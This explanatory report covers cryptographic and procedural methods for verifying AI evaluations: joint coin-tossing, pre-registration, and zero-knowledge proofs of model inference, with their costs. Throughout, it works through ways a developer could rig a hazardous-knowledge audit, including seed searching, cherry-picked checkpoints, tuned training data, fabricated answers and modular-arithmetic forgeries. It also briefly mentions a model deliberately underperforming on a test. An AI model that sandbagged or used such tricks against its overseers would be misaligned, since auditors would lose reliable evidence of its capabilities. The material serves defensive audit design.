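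Even with timestamps, a developer could log commitments to 20 different models and later open only the one that suits it. Every entry would be genuine. To prevent this, the auditor has to countersign a single commitment for the audit before the random draw.

The parties also have to keep to the planned order once work begins. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes an experiment with sixty training runs in which the researchers deposited their code and decision rules with an outside archive before generating any random seeds. They had planned not to look at any results until all sixty runs were complete, but their software evaluated each model as it finished. They had already seen the outcomes when they corrected a denominator in their records from 1,224 to 2,448. They report that they did not change the scientific protocol in response to the results, but they acknowledge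 that the intended protection failed.

### Drawing a random number together

Neither side should be able to steer the random numbers. The cryptographer Manuel Blum described a solution in 1981, for two people who want to toss a coin over the telephone. To draw a number from 0 to 999, the parties take these steps:

1. The auditor picks a number at random, say 731, and sends the developer a salted commitment to it.
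2. The developer picks a number, say 544, and sends the auditor a commitment to that.
3. Once each side has the other's commitment, both reveal their numbers and salts, and each checks that they match.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last three digits. Here the sum is 1,275, so the result is 275.

Whatever number the developer picks, each of the auditor's 1,000 possible numbers leads to a different result. The result is therefore fair as long as one side picks at random and the other must fix its number without knowing that choice. Without commitments, whoever spoke second could choose the result. For example, a developer that heard 731 and wanted the result to be 100 would answer 369.

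In practice the numbers have 256 bits, and a standard program turns the joint number into as many random choices as the audit needs. The program first picks 1,000 of the 5,000 questions, then makes a sampling seed for each answer by hashing the joint number with the question's number. If the developer's machines compute in exactly the same way each time, repeating the test with these seeds gives the same answers, so the developer gains nothing by running it hundreds of times.

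The side that reveals last has an advantage because it learns the result first. A developer that revealed last could run the test privately, see a bad score and claim that its computer had crashed to get a second draw. If its model scored 610 on average, a second draw would raise its chance of getting below 600 from about 25% to 44%. The auditor has much less to gain from a restart because it cannot run the model. The developer should therefore reveal first, and the rules should treat a refusal to reveal as a failed audit.

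Having the developer reveal first also blocks a subtler trick. Real systems often combine the numbers with XOR, a binary operation that gives zero whenever the two numbers are the same. If the auditor went first, the developer could copy the auditor's commitment and reveal the same number once the auditor had opened it. The result would always be zero, as the developer would have known from the start.

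### If the developer knows the seed or the questions first

Searching for a favourable seed takes little computing power. For the model that averages 640, trying 600 seeds in private gives about a 90% chance of at least one score below 600. That takes 600,000 short answers, which a large company can easily generate. A rerun would not expose the search, because the auditor would get the same score from the same seed.

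Several jointly drawn seeds are better than one. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) puts results from a single seed in its lowest tier of evidence. If the parties average five runs, the probability that a model with a true average of 610 scores below 600 falls from about 25% to 7%, assuming that chance affects each answer independently.

It is more dangerous for the developer to know the questions, because it can then build a model around them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* tested this with providers that saw the audit data before committing. These providers trained a model correctly, but on data they had arranged to suit the audit, and then gave valid proofs of the model's actual answers. In one case, the model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. Some of these attacks required knowing only a small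 fraction of the audit data, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose them. Six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

Most of these experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, and the tests on neural networks were only preliminary. But the weakness comes from the order of events, so it does not depend on the type of model. In the example, the developer would train the model to do badly on the 1,000 questions but keep its other hazardous knowledge.

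If the auditor draws the questions after the developer commits, the paper's upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict is 2*e*^(−2*nδ*²), where *n* is the number of questions and *δ* is the margin allowed for chance. With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, a model whose true error rate is more than four points over the limit passes less than once in 1,000 audits. By the same formula, which is conservative, 1,000 questions could reliably exclude only models more than about twelve points over. The auditor shouldn't reuse a question in a later audit once the developer has seen it.

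### Choosing among many models

The developer still decides which model to commit to. Companies save many checkpoints during training, and some will do better than others by chance. If a developer has 20 interchangeable checkpoints, each with an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real checkpoints from one training run share many mistakes, so the true figure would probably lie between 10% and 88%.

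The developer gets this advantage only if it can try all 20 checkpoints on the actual questions before choosing one. If it has to commit first, its chance stays at 10%, because luck on a practice test does not carry over to new questions. But one checkpoint may really be weaker than the rest on hazardous biology. The developer can find that checkpoint with practice tests and commit to it before the questions are drawn, so drawing fresh questions won't prevent this.

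*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a company can gain by choosing among models of nearly equal accuracy. In what the paper calls *soft manipulation*, the company trains many plausible models and presents the one that gives the result it wants, without falsifying anything. In *hard manipulation*, it edits a trained model's parameters directly to change a particular result.

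Researchers trained roughly 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four public datasets about credit, income and re-arrest. Among the models whose prediction error was at most 1% above that of a good reference model, they counted the people for whom at least one model reversed the decision. The share was 4.6% in the income data, 12.8% in the home-loan data, 38.4% in the re-arrest data and 48.5% in a small German credit dataset. When they required good results on several measures at once, the shares fell to between 3.4% and 35%.

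An audit score summarises many answers, so their wildfire example is a closer comparison. Using the reference model, they attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth in California to climate change. By choosing among similarly accurate models, they could get anything from −11% to 48%. A negative figure would mean that climate change had made such fires less likely. Their experiments used tables of data, and they caution that language models may behave differently.

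The table gives their assessment of what an auditor can detect. Each row adds to the access in the row above.

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Selective choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Ability to query the model | Missed | Missed |
| Training data and code | Found | Missed |
| Pre-registered plan | Found | Found |

Chou and colleagues treat code and data access as a single step. If the company edited the model after training, an auditor with both can repeat the training, get the unedited model and discover the edit. But if the company chose selectively from several models, the rerun reproduces the chosen model perfectly, and the files may contain no record of the rejected ones. *Pre-registration* means recording the plan, including how the company will search for and choose a model, before the work starts. The auditor can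 then check whether the model came from that plan, but still needs the code and data to do so.

The table rests on the assumption that companies, like a covert developer, avoid outright lies because the penalties are severe. A malicious developer could search in secret first and then register a plan that leads to the model it has already chosen. The plan would have a valid timestamp and look honest.

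### Pre-registering the choice

Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes models and found no setting that requires pre-registration, although researchers sometimes do it voluntarily. They recommend it for one-off analyses, which take little effort to pre-register, and point to drug trials as a precedent. Companies that constantly update their models cannot plan every change in advance, so Chou and colleagues advise them to keep dated versions. Any dispute can then focus on the model that was in use at the time.

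An AI developer often doesn't know before training which model it will end up with. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a two-stage pre-registration form that allows for this. Before training, researchers record the problem, the data and the measures of success. After training, but before they open the test data, they record the method and the training details. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), machine-learning researchers tried the form on an example task, and several might have reported biased estimates without it. In an audit, the developer could register a rule for choosing the model at the first stage, such as "the last checkpoint before release", and commit to the weights at the second.

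The record has to allow for changes to the plan. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which evaluators may depart from their registered plan if they document and justify the change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* logged 147 amendments to its own study. An auditor reading such a log should look for changes that the developer made after seeing results. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. Their reporting standard gives full credit only if the developer says whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

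If the 20 checkpoints really are interchangeable, a simpler solution is for the developer to commit to all of them in one Merkle tree and let the joint random number decide which one to test. If the developer objects, it presumably wants a particular checkpoint tested.

### Committing to the wrong thing

A developer can commit to an old or weakened model as easily as to its best one. As South and colleagues explain, a verified score tied to a hash shows that a model with those weights exists and gets that score. The developer may still serve a different model, or may have tuned this one to the test. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one of the main difficulties in verifying an evaluation is making sure that the parties evaluate the correct model. The auditor needs other evidence to identify that model, such as training records or a comparison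 with the model customers use.

Commitments to records have a similar weakness. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* notes that a commitment to the record of a calculation does not guarantee that the calculation took place, because a dishonest developer may have produced the record. The developer in the example could commit to the right weights, take part in a fair draw of questions and then make up 1,000 answers that add up to 540 without running the model.

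## Proving that an evaluation was computed correctly

A *proof of correct execution* stops the developer from making up its 1,000 answers by showing that the committed weights produce exactly those answers when run on the drawn questions.

To make such a proof, the developer writes the model as arithmetic on whole numbers and lists the equations, called *constraints*, that each step must satisfy. The developer then runs the model, records every intermediate value and commits to this record, called the *trace*. If an answer is false, the trace must violate at least one constraint.

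An auditor who opened entries at random would have almost no chance of finding that failure. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system of the same name for language models. When Sable proves a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, the trace has about 83 billion values, and a single false one can change an answer. The auditor therefore needs random checks that test all the constraints at once.

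### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Take two small matrices, written row by row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The true product of the matrices A and B is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose the developer claims that it is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The auditor picks a random vector *v*, multiplies B by *v*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *v*. If C were correct, the two results would always agree.

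- With *v* = (1, 1), B*v* is (11, 15) and A(B*v*) is (41, 93). But C*v* is (41, 94), so the auditor catches the error.
- With *v* = (1, 0), B*v* is (5, 7) and A(B*v*) is (19, 43). C*v* is also (19, 43), so the auditor misses the error. The zero in *v* has wiped out the second column, where the false entry is.

If every entry of *v* is 0 or 1, a false product can pass up to half the time. The auditor could repeat the test, but picking the entries from a much larger range is better. In the example, the two results differ by the second entry of *v*, so only a zero there hides the error. Similarly, in larger matrices, if a row of C contains an error and every entry of *v* is fixed except the one that multiplies it, only one value of the remaining entry makes the errors in the row cancel out. If the auditor picks from *p* possible values, a false product passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

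Proof systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 then form a *field*, where you can divide by anything except zero, so the argument about a single value still holds. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433. One test using a random value from a field of that size would miss a false product about once in two billion tries. Solberg therefore draws most of the random values from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, each made of four such numbers.

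The test also takes little computation. Multiplying two matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, takes about 134 billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Freivalds' test takes about 79 million. But the developer must fix C before it learns *v*. If it knew that *v* would be (1, 0), it could put any values in the second column of C.

### The sumcheck protocol

Freivalds' test requires the auditor to have both matrices, which is a drawback in an audit because one of them contains the developer's weights. The *sumcheck protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, removes this requirement. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value at a random point.

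The disputed entry in the example is a short sum, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The line *a*(*x*) = 3 + *x* passes through 3 at *x* = 0 and 4 at *x* = 1, and *b*(*x*) = 6 + 2*x* passes through 6 and 8. Multiplying them gives

*g*(*x*) = (3 + *x*)(6 + 2*x*) = 18 + 12*x* + 2*x*²,

and the entry is *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. A developer that claims 51 would fare as follows:

1. It has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51. The true one won't do, so it sends 18 + 13*x* + 2*x*².
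2. The auditor confirms that 18 + 33 is 51 and picks a random point, say *x* = 5. The developer's polynomial gives 133 there.
3. The auditor obtains *a*(5) = 8 and *b*(5) = 16 from the committed data. Their product is 128, so the claim fails.

Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two points, so the developer's chance of avoiding detection is at most 2/*p*.

Sumcheck takes thirteen rounds for a sum of 5,120 terms, because numbering the terms takes thirteen binary digits. Each round deals with one digit and halves the number of terms, until a single value is left. The auditor can first combine all the entries of a matrix product with random weights, so that one sumcheck covers the whole product. Random weights also let the auditor check many constraints at once, because a randomly weighted sum of their errors is zero if every constraint holds and almost never zero if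 any fails.

The developer could lie about *a*(5), so the auditor relies on a *polynomial commitment*, which lets the developer prove the polynomial's value at a random point without sending all the data. In Sable, the developer first encodes each column of data as a list twice as long. With this code, the lists for any two different columns differ in more than half of their positions. The developer commits to the lists in Merkle trees, then combines and folds them step by step down to the claimed value. The auditor checks the folding at 153 random positions.

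In a neural network, one of the two matrices is usually the previous layer's output. A claim about that matrix becomes the starting point for the next sumcheck. In this way, Sable works backwards from the text the model generated to the prompt, which the auditor knows.

### Rounding, softmax and lookup tables

Sums and products translate directly into constraints, but running a model also involves rounding, comparisons and exponentials. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lays out the whole calculation as a grid of numbers. Each constraint requires that two cells be equal, that the numbers in a row satisfy a polynomial equation, or that some of the numbers in a row appear together in a fixed table.

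Rounding takes an equation and a table. To show that *q* is *m*/*d* rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer supplies a remainder *r* such that

2*m* + *d* = 2*dq* + *r*, with *r* at least 0 and less than 2*d*.

For 18/5 this gives 41 = 10 × 4 + 1, so *q* is 4 and *r* is 1. Without the limit on *r*, the developer could claim that *q* is 0 and *r* is 41. The proof enforces the limit with a *lookup argument*, which shows that *r* appears in a table of the allowed values.

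Lookups also handle *softmax*, the function that turns a model's raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. No short polynomial equation describes an exponential, so Sable has a table with the rounded result for each of about 8.4 million possible inputs. The developer first subtracts the largest score from every score, which keeps the inputs within the table, and must prove that the score it subtracted is the largest. For two scores *u* and *w* with claimed maximum *M*, the equation (*M* − *u*)(*M* − *w*) = 0 shows that *M* is one of them, and lookups show that neither *M* − *u* nor *M* − *w* is negative.

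Dividing whole numbers can lose a lot of precision here. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give an example in which the true shares are one third and two thirds. If the developer stores every number as thousandths, the exponentials are 500 and 1,000 and the total is 1,500. Dividing directly and rounding gives shares of 0 and 1. Multiplying each exponential by 1,000 before dividing gives 333 and 667, the correct shares in thousandths.

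A proof for 4,096 tokens in Sable needs more than 100 billion lookups, and a method named *LogUp* checks them in bulk. Suppose the table holds 1, 2 and 3, and the developer has looked up 2, 2 and 3. It commits to how often it used each entry, and the auditor picks a random number *Z*. The two sides of this equation should match:

1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3) = 0/(*Z* − 1) + 2/(*Z* − 2) + 1/(*Z* − 3).

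If the developer had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 7), and no set of counts on the right could make the two sides equal except at a few values of *Z*. If the table holds pairs, such as an input and its exponential, a random multiplier first combines each pair into one number.

### Removing the live exchange

In the method described so far, the auditor sends a random challenge after each of the developer's messages. A 4,096-token proof in Sable uses about 500,000 challenges, so a live exchange would be slow. It would also convince only the auditor, because a regulator who read the record later would have to trust that the challenges were random.

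In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover, here the developer, compute each challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. The developer can't predict the hash, so it must choose each message before it learns the challenge. The proof then fits in a file that anyone can check at any time. Short proofs of this kind that are also zero-knowledge are called *zk-SNARKs*.

The hash must also cover the claim, including the questions, the answers and the commitment to the weights. Otherwise the developer could see the challenges and then look for a false claim that fits them. Sable hashes these items first.

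Unlike in a live protocol, a developer working alone can change a message slightly, hash again and repeat until it gets a lucky challenge, and nobody sees the failed attempts. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a false proof passes would be quite safe in a live protocol but not in a file, since a large company can easily compute a trillion hashes. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* points out that the usual security argument also relies on an idealisation, that the hash function is perfectly random.

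### One proof for each test item

South and colleagues gave an early demonstration of these methods on whole evaluations. Their software, ezkl, takes any neural network saved in ONNX, a common file format, and works in four stages.

1. *Setup.* The software turns the model into a list of constraints, a *circuit*, and produces two keys. The developer needs the large proving key to make proofs, and anyone can check them with the small verification key.
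2. *Witness.* The developer runs the model on the test data in the ordinary way. It converts each input and output to whole numbers and stores them with the hash of the weights. The proofs can follow later.
3. *Proof.* The developer makes one proof for each test item. The weights are a secret input and the test item is a public one. The proof shows that weights with the stated hash give the stated output.
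4. *Aggregation.* The developer packages the proofs as evidence for the score.

The setup also depends on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. South and colleagues use parameters to which many people contributed in turn. Such parameters are safe if at least one contributor destroyed their share of the secret. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use the same kind of parameters and report more than 75 contributors. Sable relies on hashes and doesn't need parameters generated from secret numbers.

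South and colleagues tried their method on linear regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, small image classifiers, an image generator and two small language models. The image generator was the largest, with about a million parameters. The larger language model, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters, and one proof for it took 46 minutes. Qwen2.5-32B has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as that version of nanoGPT.

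For language models, their method needs a separate proof for every token the model generates. In the example, the developer has to make 1,000 proofs if the model answers with one letter, or two million if it reasons for 2,000 tokens before each answer. The developer can make these proofs in parallel, because an ordinary run has already produced all the text. Sable makes better use of this by proving a whole reply in one pass, since the model can process all the words of a known text together.

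The conversion to whole numbers can shift the outputs by a few percent. South and colleagues advise developers to measure this shift before they start the proofs. In an audit, the parties should fix the conversion settings in the protocol, because a developer could otherwise try several and keep the one that gives the most convenient score. The auditor also has to confirm that the verification key belongs to the agreed circuit, since a valid proof made with another key may be about a different program.

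### Revealing every answer or only the score

The simplest way to package the proofs is in a single file with the verification key. The auditor checks each proof, compares the outputs with the answer key and calculates the score itself. It can also use the outputs later to investigate new questions. South and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that is accurate overall but turns out to be much less accurate for some groups of people. In a test for hazardous knowledge, an auditor with every answer could look for signs that the model underperformed on purpose, such as failing easy questions while getting harder ones right.

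The developer may not want to release so much. A competitor could train a copycat model on the outputs, and free-text answers about pathogens could be dangerous in themselves. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which a further proof covers the scoring. It shows that all the individual proofs are valid, that every one of them has the same weight hash and that comparing the outputs with the answer key gives 540. The outputs stay secret. They describe this design but report no measurements of it. (They did implement a simpler kind of aggregation, which merges the proofs but still exposes the outputs.)

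If the proof reveals only the score, the auditor can't inspect the answers afterwards, so the auditor has to review the scoring program in advance. The program has to check that each of the 1,000 questions appears exactly once.

Multiple-choice scoring is a simple comparison, but other tests are harder to score inside a proof. Scoring HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, requires running the code the model wrote. A proof that reveals only the score would have to show that the model generated each token in the right order and that the finished program ran correctly. If the main worry is publication rather than the auditor's access, the developer could give the auditor the full set under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the score.

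### Proving how the model was trained

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extend the proof to cover training. Their protocol, ZkAudit, has two parts. In the first, the developer publishes a commitment to each training example and trains the model. For every training step, the developer proves that it correctly ran the examples through the model, calculated the adjustments and updated the weights. This part ends with a commitment to the final weights.

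A public source of random numbers sets the order of the training examples, because someone who controls the order can train a model to behave differently on chosen inputs in a way that is very hard to detect.

In the second part, an auditor sends the developer a function of the data and the weights. The developer returns the result with a proof that it applied the function to the data and weights it had committed to. The function could count the correct answers on the 1,000 questions or search the training data for copyrighted images. The auditor sees neither the data nor the weights but learns the model's architecture, which an AI company may also want to keep secret.

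The experiments used a small image classifier (MobileNet v2) and a model that recommends films. The researchers made proofs for single training steps on one example at a time, which took up to five and a half minutes each for the classifier. They then trained the models in full with the same whole-number arithmetic, on pictures of skin diseases, flowers and cars and on film ratings. This lowered accuracy on the pictures by at most 0.7 percentage points. They estimated the cost of proving these full runs but did not make the proofs.

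They also worked through several audits, which cost from under a dollar to about $8,500. One checked whether a recommender was suppressing an item by comparing the item's score with those of a random sample. A sample of 600 was enough to place the item within five percentage points of its true rank, and a sample of 14,979 was enough to place it within one. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points. Another trained the recommender twice, with one change between the runs, to see how the change affected its recommendations. A third compared every flower picture in the training data with a copyright holder's picture.

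The chance of error grows with the number of proofs, since one forged proof can invalidate the whole chain. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a training run with millions of steps loses about 25 bits of security, so each proof needs an error probability below about 2⁻¹²⁵ to keep the total below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An evaluation with 1,000 proofs loses only about 10 bits.

A proof of training would help show whether a developer had edited its model after training to fail the test, because the edited weights would not match the proof. It would not help if the developer had prepared the training data for that purpose. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data, and the attacks in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* used models that providers had trained correctly on such data. No experiment in the ZkAudit paper involves a language model.

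*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* presents ZKMLOps, a framework that builds such proofs into a company's process for training, releasing and monitoring its models. The framework separates the rules of the audit from the underlying proof system, so a company could switch to a faster proof system without redesigning its audits. The paper compares several proof systems on models of increasing complexity and concludes that the approach is workable, especially where the proof can arrive some time after the result.

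### Why the developer has to test an integer model

Language models normally compute with *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Each operation rounds its result, so the final result depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the two 4s are added first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

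A proof of exact execution needs a calculation with only one correct result, but the same model weights can produce different answers to the same question even when the model is run correctly. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change with the software or the number of requests the chip is handling. A different order can slightly change the rounded totals, and so the scores of candidate words. If two words have nearly equal scores, the model may pick a different one, and everything after it can change too.

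Sable replaces the model with an exact integer version. The weights become whole numbers from −127 to 127, every rounding follows a fixed rule, and lookup tables replace the exponentials. Sampling also uses whole numbers, with a seed that depends on a number the auditor's side chooses. For a given prompt, seed and settings, the integer model therefore has exactly one correct output wherever it is defined.

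The proof covers only this integer model, not the floating-point original. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.4 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On 1,000 questions, that difference would be 14 answers, so a model that would normally score 609 would score 595 and pass the example audit. The developer should therefore also serve the integer version to customers, or the parties should set the pass mark to allow for the difference.

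The developer and auditor also have to agree on how to convert the model, since a crude conversion would lower the score further. Solberg publishes the conversion program with its random seed and calibration text, so that anyone can repeat the conversion of a public model. The auditor must not accept tables and other constants from the developer without checking them, because a developer that could choose the table of exponentials could change the model without changing its weights.

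Each Sable proof covers the complete prompt, the reply, the sampling settings and the rule for when the model stops. If the developer adds a hidden instruction to answer badly, the proof will be for a different prompt and the auditor will reject it. The developer also can't cut a reply short before the answer appears, because the shortened reply would violate the stopping rule.

For a few inputs, some intermediate value falls outside its permitted range and Sable can't produce a proof. The auditor can confirm this by running the model if the weights are public, but if they are secret it can't check, and a dishonest developer could claim such a failure for any question it wanted to leave out. In the example audit the developer wants a low score, so the safest rule is to count every question without a proof as answered correctly.

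### Equations that hold only modulo a prime

An equation can hold for the remainders modulo *p* but be false for the actual numbers, and a developer can exploit the difference.

Suppose the developer has to divide 5,000 by 4,096 and round down. The right result is 1 with a remainder of 904, because 4,096 × 1 + 904 = 5,000. Now let the developer claim a result of 520,193 and a remainder of 905. That gives

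4,096 × 520,193 + 905 = 2,130,711,433,

which is exactly 5,000 more than Sable's prime. Modulo *p* the equation is correct, and 905 is an acceptable remainder, so the false result passes both checks.

To prevent this, a further lookup has to show that the result lies in a range too small to contain 520,193. Solberg sets such limits for every constraint so that neither side of the equation can reach *p*. An equation that holds modulo *p* then also holds for the ordinary integers. It is easy to miss a necessary limit. While developing Sable, Solberg ran a random search and found false values that the existing checks would have accepted. Solberg then added another limit and a test to confirm that the system rejects those values.

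Lookups have a similar weakness. If a developer used the forbidden value 7 exactly *p* times, the fractions would add up to *p*/(*Z* − 7), which is zero modulo *p*, and the false entries would vanish from the equation. This could happen because a proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times *p*. Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most about a billion and keeps separate counts for each group.

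Sable's prime fits in a single 32-bit machine word. Some other systems use primes with about 77 digits, which are larger than any number in the model's calculation. This makes wraparound much less of a risk, but the arithmetic is slower.

### Sable's soundness error

Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2^(−103.4), or about one in 10³¹, for each round of the protocol. The weakest point is the check of the committed data at 153 random positions. In the analysis, a false commitment survives the check at each position with a probability of at most about 0.717, so it survives all 153 with a probability of at most about 2^(−73.4). The developer must solve a puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ attempts before the hash reveals the positions. Each try at getting positions that miss the false data therefore takes about a billion times more computation, and the figure of 2^(−103.4) includes this factor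 of 2³⁰.

A developer that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes, about a billion billion, would have roughly a one in ten trillion chance of passing off a false result. That chance is low enough even if the developer is malicious. The estimate depends on the analysis being right. Solberg says that no published theorem covers the exact combination of methods in the commitment, and argues for that step by combining known results. An error in the software could also let a false proof through, however low the calculated chance.

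A more immediate obstacle for a company with secret weights is that Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs an outsider could reconstruct all of them. The soundness result also assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for a public model, but checking a secret one would require an extra proof that Solberg has not built.

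Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely, and does not check random sampling. That would be enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model answers immediately with a single letter.

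## What proofs of correct execution cost

Proving all 1,000 answers in the example audit could cost as little as $64 in rented computing. This estimate comes from measurements of Sable, the proof system for integer language models described above, and assumes that the weights are public and that each question and its answer fit within 4,096 tokens. The cheapest kind of company audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000, so the proofs would add at most about 0.02% at that price.

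Proofs have drawbacks beyond the rental bill. The developer needs a machine with enough memory, the auditor has to store and check the proofs, and engineers have to build and review the software. The integer model is also slightly worse than the original. A developer with secret weights needs a different system, with tighter limits.

### The bill for 1,000 requests

Solberg measured Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, using one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor (GPU). A proof for one sequence of 4,096 tokens, counting prompt and reply together, took 92.5 seconds, which costs 6.4 cents at a public rental price of $2.50 an hour. A single proof covering four such sequences took 253 seconds. This lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per sequence, because the four share the work on the weights and use the GPU more efficiently.

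Multiplying these measurements up to 1,000 requests gives the following totals.

| | One request per proof | Four requests per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 1,000 | 250 |
| GPU time | 26 hours | 18 hours |
| GPU rental | $64 | $44 |
| Proof data to store | 132 GiB | 58 GiB |
| Checking time on one processor core | 5.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| GPU memory | 37 GiB | 64 GiB |

The proofs are independent of each other, so 26 GPUs could finish those in the first column in about an hour. The machine also needs 101 GiB of ordinary memory for single requests and 155 GiB for groups of four, so a well-equipped workstation would be enough.

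Solberg's prompts were random tokens, but the content of the tokens and their split between prompt and reply make almost no difference to the time. Many test questions are much shorter than 4,096 tokens. In Solberg's sample of MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, a prompt with five worked examples averages about 700 tokens. That would leave more than 3,000 tokens for the model to reason before it answers.

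The totals exclude some one-time work. The developer has to commit to the weights once for each model, and the first run on a new type of machine spends about 24 minutes compiling the software.

A single proof is 134.8 MiB, and the auditor can check it in 18.8 seconds without a GPU. Solberg considers this size acceptable for an auditor but impractical to send to customers with every reply. The usual remedy, which Solberg has only partly built, is a second, much smaller proof that the first one passes its checks.

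### Proving time compared with running time

Proving the integer model's run on a text with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Solberg's own software. For the 4,096-token text, that software took 1.86 seconds. A standard serving program running an ordinary 8-bit version of the model would take about 1.1 seconds, and the proof takes about 90 times as long as that.

The multiple also falls as the model writes a larger share of the text. A model reads a prompt quickly because it processes all the tokens together, but it writes its reply one token at a time. The proof takes about as long either way, so the multiple is higher for a test like Solberg's, which had a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens.

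If half of the 4,096 tokens are the model's own reasoning, each request would use about 5.4 seconds of GPU time at the speed Solberg's software reached with 32 requests running at once. Proving it would take about 17 times as long. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests a company could describe the same proof as either 17 or 90 times slower than ordinary use. An auditor planning a budget should therefore ask for GPU-hours rather than a ratio.

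### What the integer model loses

On Wikipedia text, Sable's integer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% and 93.9% for two common 8-bit versions of the same model. The integer model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% and 1.6% higher for the 8-bit versions.

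Test scores fell less than one might expect from these figures, because a different next word often leads to the same answer. The integer model scored 1.4 points lower on MMLU and 0.6 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The conversion can also change how a model behaves. Solberg converted a second model, Qwen3-32B, and tested both versions on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The integer version began 527 of its answers by thinking aloud step by step, compared with 92 for the original. This change accounted for most of the 1.7 points the integer version lost. In an audit for hazardous knowledge, a similar shift might change how often the model refuses to answer. The parties should therefore try both versions on practice questions before they set the pass mark.

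Greater precision would reduce the loss but make the proofs slower. Solberg traced more than a third of the perplexity gap in Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit numbers that determine which earlier words matter. Using 12 bits would close that part of the gap but increase proving time by an estimated 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

Serving the integer version to customers would ensure that the tested model is also the one in use, but it adds an ongoing expense. With 32 simultaneous requests, Solberg's software generated 213 tokens a second in total, compared with 366 for the ordinary 8-bit version. The developer would therefore need about 1.7 times as many GPUs to handle the same traffic, which for a popular product would cost far more than the proofs for one audit.

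### FlashProve and hidden weights

Few AI companies would use Sable on a secret model, since its proofs would reveal the weights after about nineteen audits of this size. FlashProve avoids this leak. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops cryptographic proofs, and released it in November 2026.

Anthropic ran its tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model. It is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters on each token, about 17 billion of 400 billion. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100, a GPU common in data centres, processes about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB. The machine also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

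The figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token the model reads, but by default the proof checks only one token of output per request. The figure also depends on handling many requests together. Solberg reports that a batch of 24 requests took 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another way to check a model's output (unrelated to Meta's model of the same name), reports that a single request takes 58.8 seconds.

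An audit with single-letter answers needs only one token per answer, and the auditor has all 1,000 questions ready at once. At the measured rate, 42 batches would take 2.6 GPU-hours. The developer would first need 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and could use that commitment for about 16 million requests.

The auditor would receive 1,000 proofs totaling about 19 GB. Checking one proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so it is much faster to check 24 proofs at once, each on its own thread. Checking all 1,000 this way would take about 15 minutes if the parallel checks do not slow each other down.

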